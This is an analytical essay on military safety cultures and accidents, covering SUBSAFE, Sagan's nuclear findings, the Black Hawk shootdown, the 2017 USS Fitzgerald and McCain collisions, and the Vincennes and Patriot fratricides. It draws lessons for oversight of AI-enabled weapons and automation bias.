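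Even so, SUBSAFE decayed in its third decade. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety and quality office to strengthen its reviews, and the office's audits found discrepancies. A group of senior experts then examined the program and found complacency "fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. A force's safety practices can therefore weaken without the loss of a submarine, and an accident count would not have revealed the problem.

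SUBSAFE is probably the best evidence in this debate that an armed force can be careful for decades. It is weaker evidence that militaries are cautious in general, because the Navy adopted these rules only after 129 people had died. The flight deck and SUBSAFE also achieve safety in nearly opposite ways. Carrier crews rely on judgment and unwritten knowledge, whereas submarine builders follow written rules and need a specialist's formal approval for any exception, an approach that the term "military discipline" fits much better.

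### Sagan on secrecy and discipline

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear forces of the Cold War. These forces had money, strict discipline and overwhelming reasons to avoid an accident, so they should have been a favorable case for the reliability theorists. Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents and concluded that backup systems, disciplined personnel and learning by trial and error had not made the forces safe.

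Sagan's explanation is partly political. People in an organization have their own interests, such as a promotion or their unit's reputation, and honestly reporting a near miss can damage both. He found that cover-ups and political maneuvering limited what anyone learned from the incidents. Perrow, who welcomed Sagan's book, adds that investigators tend to blame the lowest-ranking operators first. This suits everyone else, because replacing or retraining an operator costs less than redesigning a system.

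Discipline can make this worse. Teaching slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, list the dark side of discipline among Sagan's main points. A soldier who has learned to obey, protect the unit and keep secrets may carry out procedures very well but be slow to report that one is failing. This undercuts the common argument that military users will handle AI safely because they follow orders. Soldiers told to check every target, for example, may follow that rule but not speak up when the checking becomes impossible.

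Sagan also doubted the value of adding backups, which can fail together or encourage people to take more risks. His doubt applies to a human who reviews a machine's recommendations. Suppose that targeting software picks a wrong target 1 time in 100, and that an officer who examines the evidence independently misses 1 wrong target in 100. Together they let through 1 wrong target in 10,000 recommendations. If the officer approves half of the recommendations without looking, the rate rises to 0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 1 in 200. The review then only halves the software's error rate, although an organization chart would show the same two checks.

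Sagan wrote that the nuclear forces had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He blamed their problems on the inherent limits of organizations rather than on bad management, which is a more discouraging conclusion because competent leaders cannot remove those limits.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

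On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the helicopters were flying an announced route, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots flew past the helicopters to look at them before firing. A US radar aircraft was also on duty, and its crew was supposed to keep track of both groups.

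Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and found no single blunder large enough to explain it. He described a "practical drift," in which what units do slowly departs from what their written procedures require. The procedures required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but helicopters had come to fly in first, and their crews stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Such habits made sense to the people who had them and caused no trouble for a long time, but became deadly when the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was following the written plan.

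Perrow praises Snook for connecting the mistakes of individuals with those of their units and of the whole system. He notes that the hundreds of remedial steps commanders took afterwards were largely irrelevant, and that only one sortie in more than 1,000 had gone wrong. A unit could easily take a thousand uneventful flights as proof that its shortcuts were safe.

Snook's case is awkward for the reliability theorists, who admire front-line workers for getting around foolish rules. Leveson and colleagues agree that operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring bad procedures, but operators have also caused accidents by ignoring good ones, and people can usually tell which kind they ignored only afterwards. With AI, units could drift away from procedures quickly. Suppose an order requires officers to compare each recommended target with recent imagery. If the first 300 recommendations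 are all correct, a busy unit may start checking only the ones that look odd. Another unit might then treat every approved target as fully checked.

### How the reliability theorists can reply

Rochlin and colleagues were trying to explain why a few organizations do so much better than expected. They begin their 1987 article by granting that the idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in experience and theory, and they never claimed that good organization makes accidents impossible. One accident elsewhere therefore doesn't refute their argument.

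They can also argue that reliability is a condition that organizations lose. In February 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship and sank it, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), an anesthesia safety foundation that draws lessons from other dangerous work, crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain's actions did not do so, and the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. (SUBSAFE would not have helped, because it covers the submarine's ability to keep water out and surface, not how the captain maneuvers it.)

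This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If researchers call a crew reliable only until it has an accident, no accident can count as evidence against the theory. To test it, they would need to identify unreliable crews before an accident, for instance by recording how often juniors challenge their seniors.

Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader could take the nuclear near misses that Sagan documented as proof of luck or as proof that the defenses were robust. They think both sides of the debate also confuse reliability with safety. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software took a normal signal from the unfolding legs as a sign that the craft had landed, and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both did what their specifications required. Similarly, a drone could reliably hit every vehicle that matches its target description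 and still kill civilians if the description also fits their trucks.

### Whether AI-enabled weapons meet the conditions

Peacetime carrier landings and SUBSAFE shared several advantages, although neither had all of them in full. The clearest was fairly stable technology. Carriers have changed a good deal since the 1920s, but the Navy introduced improvements such as the angled deck slowly. The people who run such systems know almost everything technical about them. Nobody, including its developers, knows a large AI model that well, and a supplier may replace it every month. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet navy to go through several training periods of two or three years each, and to lose lives, before it approached Western performance with its first large carriers. Most military AI units are still inexperienced by that standard.

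Stability is a matter of degree, though. SUBSAFE has adapted to computerized steering on newer submarines, and some autonomous weapons are old and change little. A warship's Phalanx gun, for example, is much closer in stability to the carrier's arresting gear than to a language model that summarizes intelligence. A service could also freeze one version of a model for a year if it accepted that an enemy might have a newer one.

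The second advantage is protected money and staff, which even the successful programs had trouble keeping. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that downsizing made him worry about SUBSAFE's future technical support. Safety work on military AI is less protected. The Pentagon has sharply cut its independent testing office, and most posts in its AI oversight office were empty in early 2026. Losing a submarine is a national disaster, which helps sustain safety funding, but a bad target recommendation may never become public.

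SUBSAFE's independent technical authority is the feature that a service could copy most directly. The service would have to appoint specialists responsible for the standards in an area such as image recognition, give them the power to stop a program, and require them to sign for every exception. They could work inside the service, as SUBSAFE's do, if they did not report to the program manager. The Pentagon has no close equivalent for AI, because the senior officials who can veto some autonomous weapons are generalists, and its independent testers have the expertise but cannot block production.

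SUBSAFE's paperwork would transfer less well to AI. An inspector can test a pipe joint and record that it is sound. A developer's records of a model's training data, its test scores and the version troops received would help investigators after an accident, but they wouldn't establish that the model will recognize an ambulance in a street unlike those in its tests.

The hardest condition to meet is that safety should not compete with combat. On a submarine the two mostly align, because a boat that floods can't fight. An AI-enabled weapon is built to attack, often quickly, and a commander who waits for a better identification may lose the target or the unit. The conflict is smaller for software that schedules repairs and for planned strikes where hours of delay don't matter. It is greatest when troops under attack rely on a machine because they have no time to check it. Neither the carrier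 studies nor SUBSAFE offers evidence about how well an organization performs under those conditions.

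## The 2017 destroyer collisions and pressure to stay ready

Pressure can wear down a force's safety practices in peacetime too. In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers based in Yokosuka, Japan, collided with merchant ships in calm weather, and 17 sailors died. Neither ship's controls were what people now call AI, but one ship had new steering software that its crew did not understand. Both belonged to a fleet whose commanders kept sending ships to sea with expired training certifications.

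### The *Fitzgerald*

Early on June 17, the *Fitzgerald* was crossing a busy shipping lane southwest of Yokosuka at about 20 knots. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain and the second-in-command had left the bridge at about 11 p.m. By 1 a.m. three merchant ships were approaching from the right, and international rules required the *Fitzgerald* to keep clear of them. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for safe navigation, mistook the container ship *ACX Crystal* for another vessel that would pass farther away, and did not call the captain.

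Sailors in the combat information center, where a warship combines radar and other data, should have warned the bridge. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) describes them as inattentive and unaware of several nearby ships. When the officer of the deck finally ordered a hard left turn, the officer who was supposed to relay the order froze. Another sailor turned the rudder about 30 seconds before the collision. The *Crystal*'s bow tore a hole about 13 by 17 feet below the waterline, flooding a sleeping compartment, and seven sailors died.

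The *Fitzgerald* had gone through a navigation assessment four months before its collision. In most of the exercises, the assessors made handwritten notes about poor communication between the bridge and other parts of the ship, but they did not mention the pattern in their summary.

### The *McCain*, minute by minute

The *John S. McCain* had received a new computerized steering and throttle system in 2016. Sailors could steer the ship from five places, including two neighboring bridge consoles, the helm and the lee helm. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official investigation, explains that in "backup manual" mode any station could take the steering without permission from the station that had it. The computer-assisted modes had a safeguard against accidental transfers, but the crew typically used backup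 manual, according to Soule.

Before dawn on August 21, the ship was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, and ordered the crew to shift control of the throttles to the lee helm. The table combines the Singaporean and American accounts of what happened next.

| Time | What the crew did and believed | What was happening |
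|---|---|---|
| 4:36 | The captain orders backup manual steering | Any station can now take the steering |
| About 5:20 | Sailors start moving the throttles to the lee helm | The steering moves there too, and the two throttles become unlinked |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reports that the steering has failed | The steering works, but from the next console. Nobody is applying the right rudder needed to hold course, so the ship turns left. The tanker *Alnic MC* is less than 0.3 nautical miles away |
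| 5:22 | The captain orders 10 knots, then 5, and the lee helmsman thinks he is slowing the ship | Only the left propeller slows. The right one keeps pushing at the setting for 20 knots, so the ship turns left faster |
| 5:23 | Sailors at the stern take the steering, the helmsman takes it back, and the stern takes it again | In testing the rudder, the stern station swings it 33 degrees to the left |
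| Just before 5:24 | The crew applies right rudder and matches the throttles | The turn stops, but the tanker's bow hits seconds later |

Ten sailors died. The steering had never failed, but control of it changed hands four times in the last two minutes before the collision. The ship's logs show that when the first order to slow took effect, the left propeller was set to 44 revolutions per minute and the right one to 87. The officers on the bridge did not notice because nobody was checking how the lee helmsman carried out the orders.

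Pressing the emergency override button on the bridge console could probably have prevented the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that this would have restored control of the steering, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. Both the helmsman and the officer of the deck misunderstood the button and saw no reason to press it. According to Paradies (2019), on the website of an accident-analysis company, the helmsman thought it would transfer steering to the stern, as he had been taught in training. The officer of the deck thought it would only put the steering into manual mode, which she believed it was already in.

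### A crew that had never learned the system

The Navy had given these sailors little chance to do better. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. Three members of the bridge team, including the lee helmsman, were on loan from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had different steering controls. The *McCain*'s roster listed two of them as qualified from the day they came aboard. The NTSB also found that the bridge team, and the lee helmsman in particular, were acutely fatigued. The captain had put off calling up a larger, more specialized navigation team until 6 a.m., partly to give the crew more rest. His second-in-command and his navigator had advised against the delay.

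The design was partly at fault. The Navy's reviewers found the touchscreens so crowded that most of the sailors they interviewed used a trackball and buttons instead. Crews on 8 of the first 12 ships to receive an integrated bridge system immediately reported that they intermittently lost throttle control when changing speed quickly. The Navy took nine months to fix the problem across the fleet. The designers had also assumed a bridge team of about three, at a time when the Navy was cutting crews to save money. The Navy went back to larger teams in 2013 but did not revise its guidance to the engineers.

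The submarine force handled the same kind of change much better. When a submarine gets new tactical systems, its orders list which sailors' qualifications are no longer valid and set out a plan for earning them again. The *McCain* received long but ambiguous guidance three months before its upgrade, and the list of training needs left out the enlisted sailors who steer the ship. The submarine rule would also work well for AI. If a supplier replaces a model that officers use to choose targets, the officers' experience with the old model may mislead them about the new one, and somebody has to decide whether they are still qualified.

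### More work for fewer ships

The commanders who sent these ships out were short of ships. A month after the second collision, John Pendleton, a director at GAO, told the Senate in *Navy Readiness* (2017) that the fleet had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, while the number deployed overseas had stayed at about 100. The share of the fleet deployed had therefore risen from 30 to 36 percent, so the average ship spent about a fifth more time deployed.

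The Navy kept its Japan-based ships at sea for more days by cutting the time for everything else. It scheduled cruisers and destroyers based in the United States to spend 26 percent of their time in dedicated training, but scheduled none for those based in Japan. Crews in Japan learned what they could between missions, which Navy personnel called "train on the margins". The cruisers and destroyers under the Seventh Fleet, which runs operations in the western Pacific, averaged 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016.

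The crews were also overworked. In the early 2000s the Navy had reduced the number of sailors per ship without analysis to support the cuts. It later reversed some of the cuts, but its standard workweek still left out much of the work sailors did. Some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week.

Certifications lapsed as a result. To earn one, a crew must complete a set of exercises in a particular skill, such as seamanship or air defense. In January 2015, 7 percent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37 percent had, and more than two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. The share of ships affected was higher, since each crew holds several certifications. CNN (2017) reported GAO's finding that 8 of the 11 ships had expired certifications in areas that included seamanship. The Navy's reviewers found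 that nearly every Japan-based ship had at least one expired certification.

### Permission to sail anyway

When a certification expired and the crew could not renew it quickly, Navy rules required the captain to write a "risk assessment mitigation plan". The plan had to explain why the certification had lapsed, what could go wrong, what the ship would do about it (such as borrowing experienced sailors) and when the crew would recertify. Headquarters was then supposed to decide whether the ship was fit for its mission. The Navy expected such cases to be rare.

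By 2017 these plans were normal, and every Japan-based ship with an expired certification had one. Almost all of them listed too little training time as the cause and rescheduling the training as the remedy. Rescheduling did nothing to reduce the danger in the meantime. The reviewers concluded that the process had become an "administrative acknowledgement" that certifications had expired, but headquarters still relied on the plans when it assigned missions.

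Each approval could look reasonable on its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lapsed certification doubles a ship's yearly risk of a serious collision from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. A commander who lets one such ship sail for a year adds half a percentage point of risk and will almost certainly see nothing go wrong. If commanders do the same for 11 ships over two years, the chance of at least one collision rises from about 10 percent to about 20 percent, although nobody decided to accept the higher risk. According to the reviewers, success made this worse, because commanders took the ships' completed missions as evidence that their earlier decisions had been right.

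This is hard to reconcile with the claim that hierarchy makes armed forces careful. The Navy had written standards, inspectors and a formal procedure for exceptions, and the chain of command used that procedure to waive the standards one ship at a time. The commanders were under real pressure, since some missions, such as ballistic missile defense, were very important. But the Seventh Fleet had stopped ranking its tasks, and in the reviewers' words "every task was a priority". It also generally did not ask for more ships.

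However, enforcing the certifications might not have prevented the collisions. Both destroyers held valid navigation certifications, but the exercises for these relied heavily on checklists and did not test whether the bridge and the combat information center could work together to avoid other ships. The crews lacked this skill. The more advanced surface warfare certification did require some of that teamwork, but the Navy had let it lapse on both ships.

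The Navy had been warned before the collisions. An internal review in 2010 had already linked cost-cutting to a decline in readiness. In May 2015, GAO warned that ships in Japan had no dedicated training time. The Pentagon agreed and reported that it had drawn up new schedules, but those for cruisers and destroyers were still under review in August 2017. The Pentagon had broadly agreed with all 14 recommendations that Pendleton listed but had carried out only one.

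### Who was to blame

The official accounts agree on most of the facts but assign blame differently. The Navy's collision report on the *Fitzgerald* lists only failures by the ship's leaders and watchstanders. The Comprehensive Review also blamed the crews first, but it went on to blame headquarters and a "can-do" culture that discouraged anyone from turning down a mission. An admiral in charge of one of the Navy's main fleet commands oversaw that review.

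The Navy secretary wanted a broader study, and the group that wrote it included no serving admirals, according to Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017). The study was harder on the leadership, concluding that leaders had gradually accepted greater risk and relaxed safety standards "to meet operational and fiscal demands", as the U.S. Navy (2018) summarized it in testimony to Congress. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases High Level Readiness Review* quotes a passage that describes individual accountability for human error, on its own, as "insufficient and hollow".

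The NTSB, which is outside the Navy, identified a different probable cause for each collision. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) lists the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause of the *McCain* collision and the bridge team's mistakes as contributing factors. The NTSB also found that the touchscreen design had made those mistakes more likely. According to Belgian-Navy.be's *NTSB issues final report on USS Fitzgerald collision* (2020), the probable cause of the *Fitzgerald* collision was the bridge team's failure to act early, and poor Navy oversight was a further factor.

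That split seems right. The *Fitzgerald*'s officers neglected basic duties, whereas nobody had taught the *McCain*'s crew to use its navigation system. *Machine Failing* traces the *McCain*'s problems further back, to how the Navy bought the software. In a ProPublica investigation that gCaptain reprinted, a Navy spokesman rejected this emphasis, saying that the navigation system had not played a major role and citing human error along with "complacency, indifference, non-compliance, overconfidence". A service that explains an accident this way has little reason to change the software.

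### What the Navy changed

After the collisions, the Navy planned to put physical throttles and simpler touchscreens on new destroyers and to refit 32 existing ones over seven years. A sailor can see and feel the position of a physical lever, so a mismatch between two throttles is much easier to notice.

To deal with the waivers, the Comprehensive Review called for the Navy to cancel every existing risk plan immediately, until inspectors had assessed each ship based in Japan. It also recommended a permanent headquarters in the region to maintain, train and certify the ships, because the commander who needed them for missions had also been judging whether they were ready. The Navy's submarine safety program had separated those two jobs decades earlier.

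The Navy's reviewers also called for a fatigue policy with regular sleep schedules. The NTSB went further and recommended that the Navy adopt the international rest standards for merchant sailors. The civilian ship, the *Alnic*, had managed fatigue more carefully than the destroyer. Its bridge team had logged their hours of rest, and the Singaporean investigators found them well rested.

The tanker's crew also broke their company's rules, which called for five people on the bridge and manual steering in the strait. Only three people were on watch, and the ship was on autopilot. The NTSB thought it unlikely that more people on the tanker's bridge would have changed the outcome.

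## Automated air defense: the Vincennes and the Patriot fratricides

The *McCain*'s crew misunderstood software that steered their ship. Air-defense crews depend on software that tracks aircraft and can launch missiles at them, and they may have only a minute to catch its mistakes. The United States has used two such systems since the 1980s, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, the kind of mistaken attack on one's own side that soldiers call fratricide.

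### How the systems choose targets

In both systems, when the radar detects an object, the computer opens a "track", a running record of the object's position and speed. A person or the software then decides what the object is. The system sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the object could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder, so crews and software also consider its speed, its location and any signals it gives off. Patriot's computers can also tell types of missile apart and work out where they will land, according to MIT Technology Review, and they show their conclusions as icons on a screen.

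*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024) compares the two systems and shows that they have much the same modes. A person can identify each track by hand or leave that to the computer. In semi-automatic mode, the computer points out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive weapons like these from senior review, on the assumption that an operator can intervene in time.

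Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic rules for querying aircraft, identifying them and firing at them. Patriot operators have less choice. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary aircraft, where targets are far easier to misidentify.

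When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they needed it, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for manual control. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was very pleased with the system afterward. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default. So the Army dropped a sensible restriction largely because of one short war against one kind of target.

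### July 3, 1988

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian military, and headed toward the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The captain, Will Rogers, had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the *Stark*, the year before, and the Navy had since told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an unusual assault around the July 4 weekend. These details come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*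 (1988), which includes a long commentary by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The first serious mistake was misidentifying the airliner. A sailor queried the aircraft's transponder with the equipment set to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas. The sailor had to keep adjusting that setting by hand to follow a moving target. The equipment probably picked up a different aircraft, and it received a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The sailor announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody else in the combat information center objected. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. It was also 27 minutes late, so it matched no scheduled departure.

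Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. The altitude reports he received were correct until the plane was about 15 miles away. A sailor then reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, and three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was in fact climbing and had passed 13,000 feet, as the ship's sensors had accurately recorded.

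The inquiry never worked out why the crew thought the airliner was descending. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding describes a later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. The *Vincennes* had labeled the airliner track 4474, while another American ship, the *Sides*, had labeled it 4131. Aegis may have matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and reused 4474 for a Navy plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about track 4474 would have been given information about the Navy plane, which was descending. Sailors may instead have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

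With a better display, the crew might have noticed either error. Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with the next during a gun battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the contractor that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s Jaffe argued for a rate-of-change indicator, to the point of "literally screaming" at a boss, but lost the argument.

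A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the mistaken report was probably not decisive, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft much as it treated a suspected F-14. Crowe was hardly a neutral judge, since he had initially announced that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. Both claims were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. But his argument about the altitude is reasonable, and it weakens any account that blames only the display. He still recommended that the Navy look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens.

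The official inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the plane as civilian and that the crew failed to recognize this. In Crowe's words, Aegis "was never advertised as being capable" of identifying types of aircraft. The crew misread accurate measurements rather than rejecting a correct identification.

### Tests that crews could predict

Three weeks after the shootdown, Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), published a critical review of how the Navy had tested Aegis. It had conducted its interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so the shootdown could not have influenced the answers. According to *Machine Failing*, some of the testing took place at RCA's site in Moorestown, New Jersey, which was on land and could not fire missiles. The version of Aegis that RCA tested there also differed from the one on ships.

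Tests at sea had a different weakness. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could see other aircraft leaving the range shortly before an attack began, so they could work out roughly when and from which direction a target would appear. A crew could do very well without ever having to distinguish an airliner from possible attackers, the task the *Vincennes* crew failed at. The Navy's operational test of Aegis therefore provided little evidence of how it would perform in crowded airspace.

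### The Patriot cases of 2003

The Patriot's role in the invasion of Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no general mission to attack aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the IFF system had failed. They described the American crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognize the jet, according to The Register (2004). *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre as saying that testers had already discovered that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had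 corrected the fault or taught operators about it.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy battery's and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before a missile was fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode. In the third case, on April 2, the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But a battery in automatic mode needed only a ready launcher to fire, and the system fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own radar and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. According to Hawley, the officer either did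 not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

Interference between Patriot radars probably created the false missile. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sketched how this could happen (Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*). A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If two similar radars follow the same aircraft, one may receive an echo of the other's pulse and treat it as its own. The error in the measured distance is then

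(*c*Δ*t* + Δ*R*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is the difference between the times at which the two radars sent their pulses, and Δ*R* is the difference in the distances the pulses traveled. With a Δ*t* of 100 microseconds, the first term alone puts a "ghost" 15 kilometers from the real aircraft. If the timing drifts, the ghost moves, and software could mistake its path for a missile's.

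A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reviewed all three incidents. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended and none caused damage. It was much more critical of everything else. The IFF system had "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Batteries also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace, because the major air-defense systems did not reliably share or match their tracks. And the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted.

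### Three errors in twelve

*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 Patriot engagements, or 25 percent. That total apparently includes the F-16 case, in which the Patriot did not fire. Hawley counts two in 11, or 18 percent. Either way the sample is tiny. If each engagement is independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 2 to 52 percent for two in 11, and about 5 to 57 percent for three in 12.

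The share of Patriot's targets that were friendly also depended on how many enemy missiles there were to shoot at. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles during the same weeks in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. It shot down two of those aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, even this low rate made two of its 11 targets friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had been the same, the figure would have been 2 in 902. To show in advance that the loss rate was no higher than 1 in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 realistic trials without a failure.

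(The 1 in 20,000 is only a rough guide. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, and others passed several. The Defense Science Board thought that the number of occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft ran into the millions.)

So the small sample leaves the true error rate very uncertain, but the incidents are no less alarming. The main faults behind the Tornado's loss were known before the war, so the loss was not bad luck that would probably have evened out over more engagements. Pilots also had reason to be afraid. According to *Machine Failing*, they already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

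### What explains the accidents

Normal accident theorists would blame complex systems that leave no time to recover from surprises. The high-reliability school would look at crews and the organizations that train them. Ding traces the problem to an earlier stage, when the military writes requirements and a contractor develops the software with little help from the people who will use it. Users may then get confusing displays, and developers may miss hazards because they do not know how troops will operate the system. When users do find a hazard, it may be too late or too expensive to redesign anything.

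Each explanation fits something in these cases, so the useful evidence is what only one of them explains. *Machine Failing* proposes a good test. A known fault that came from the development process, added no complexity and could not have been fixed by training would favor Ding's theory over both rivals.

The Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991 comes closest. Its tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the computer ran, according to a congressional audit quoted by the AI Incident Database. Specialists already understood the fault, so it was not a mysterious interaction. Regular contact with the troops would probably have shown them how long the computer really ran. Even this case is not quite pure, because a crew with clear instructions to restart the computer regularly could have avoided the error.

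The F/A-18 shootdown is the best case for normal accident theory. Interference created a false track, a safety measure changed the effect of an ordinary order, and an interceptor that found no missile hit an aircraft. That combination would have been hard to predict. The new precaution also contributed to the accident, which complicates the case for making automated weapons safe by adding checks. But better training might have prevented the shootdown if it had taught the officer exactly what "ready" would do.

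Complexity explains the Tornado shootdown less well, because testers knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and exercises had exposed the IFF fault. Training explains only part of it, since even a more skilled crew would have had perhaps a minute and little reliable information to overrule the computer. Ding attributes these faults in Patriot to how the Army and Raytheon, its main contractor, developed it.

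That seems only partly right. Users and testers had found and reported the problems, but the Pentagon did not fix them in the years before the war. More flexible software development would have made repairs easier, but somebody still had to decide to pay for them. The Defense Science Board also treated combat identification as a weakness that went beyond Patriot, and new Patriot software could not have repaired a transponder on a British jet.

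Hawley's own experience points more toward the organization. In 1992, after the Gulf War, the psychologist wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. More than a decade later, a specialist on the team investigating the fratricides told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The paper predates the accidents, its warning was specific, and the Army moved in the opposite direction, which makes it stronger evidence than the neglected warnings investigators can nearly always find after a crash.

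The *Vincennes* is the hardest case to interpret. If Aegis did swap the track numbers, complexity theorists can call that an unforeseeable coincidence, but *Machine Failing* argues that a system that renumbers tracks by itself should at least tell the operator. The crew also had weaknesses. A fellow officer told *Newsweek* that the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used the screen as a place for sticky notes. The argument Jaffe lost more than a decade earlier is still strong evidence for Ding, since it concerned the very information that the crew got wrong. However, the account is Jaffe's own later recollection, and Jaffe was an engineer inside the company with recent combat experience, so the Navy's contractor did hear a user's view and overruled it.

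The process gave other users little chance to add theirs. RCA sent the Navy a written specification, and the Navy's representatives came back for a single meeting of a few hours. The official report on the shootdown names the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Officers who operate ships usually staff the boards that investigate such incidents, and they may not want to implicate the senior officials who bought the equipment. This biases the evidence, because if investigators rarely examine software design, the public record will contain more crew errors than design errors whatever the true balance is.

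*Machine Failing* also describes a case in which better development seems to have helped. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house programming unit, which builds tools in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team deployed several fixes within 12 hours. But this was one mission, and a planning failure would at worst have left an aircraft without fuel from a tanker or made it land in the wrong country. A team that changed a missile's targeting rules in 12 hours would leave testers almost no time to check them.

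### Two services, similar machines

Aegis and Patriot have similar automation, but the Navy and the Army taught their crews different attitudes toward it. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias toward the system and the Navy's as a bias toward the human.

Before 2003, Army training relied on rote drills that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews qualified by carrying out set procedures correctly, so they could qualify without ever facing a case in which the computer was wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, in at least one of the fratricides Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. Hawley concludes that automation in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

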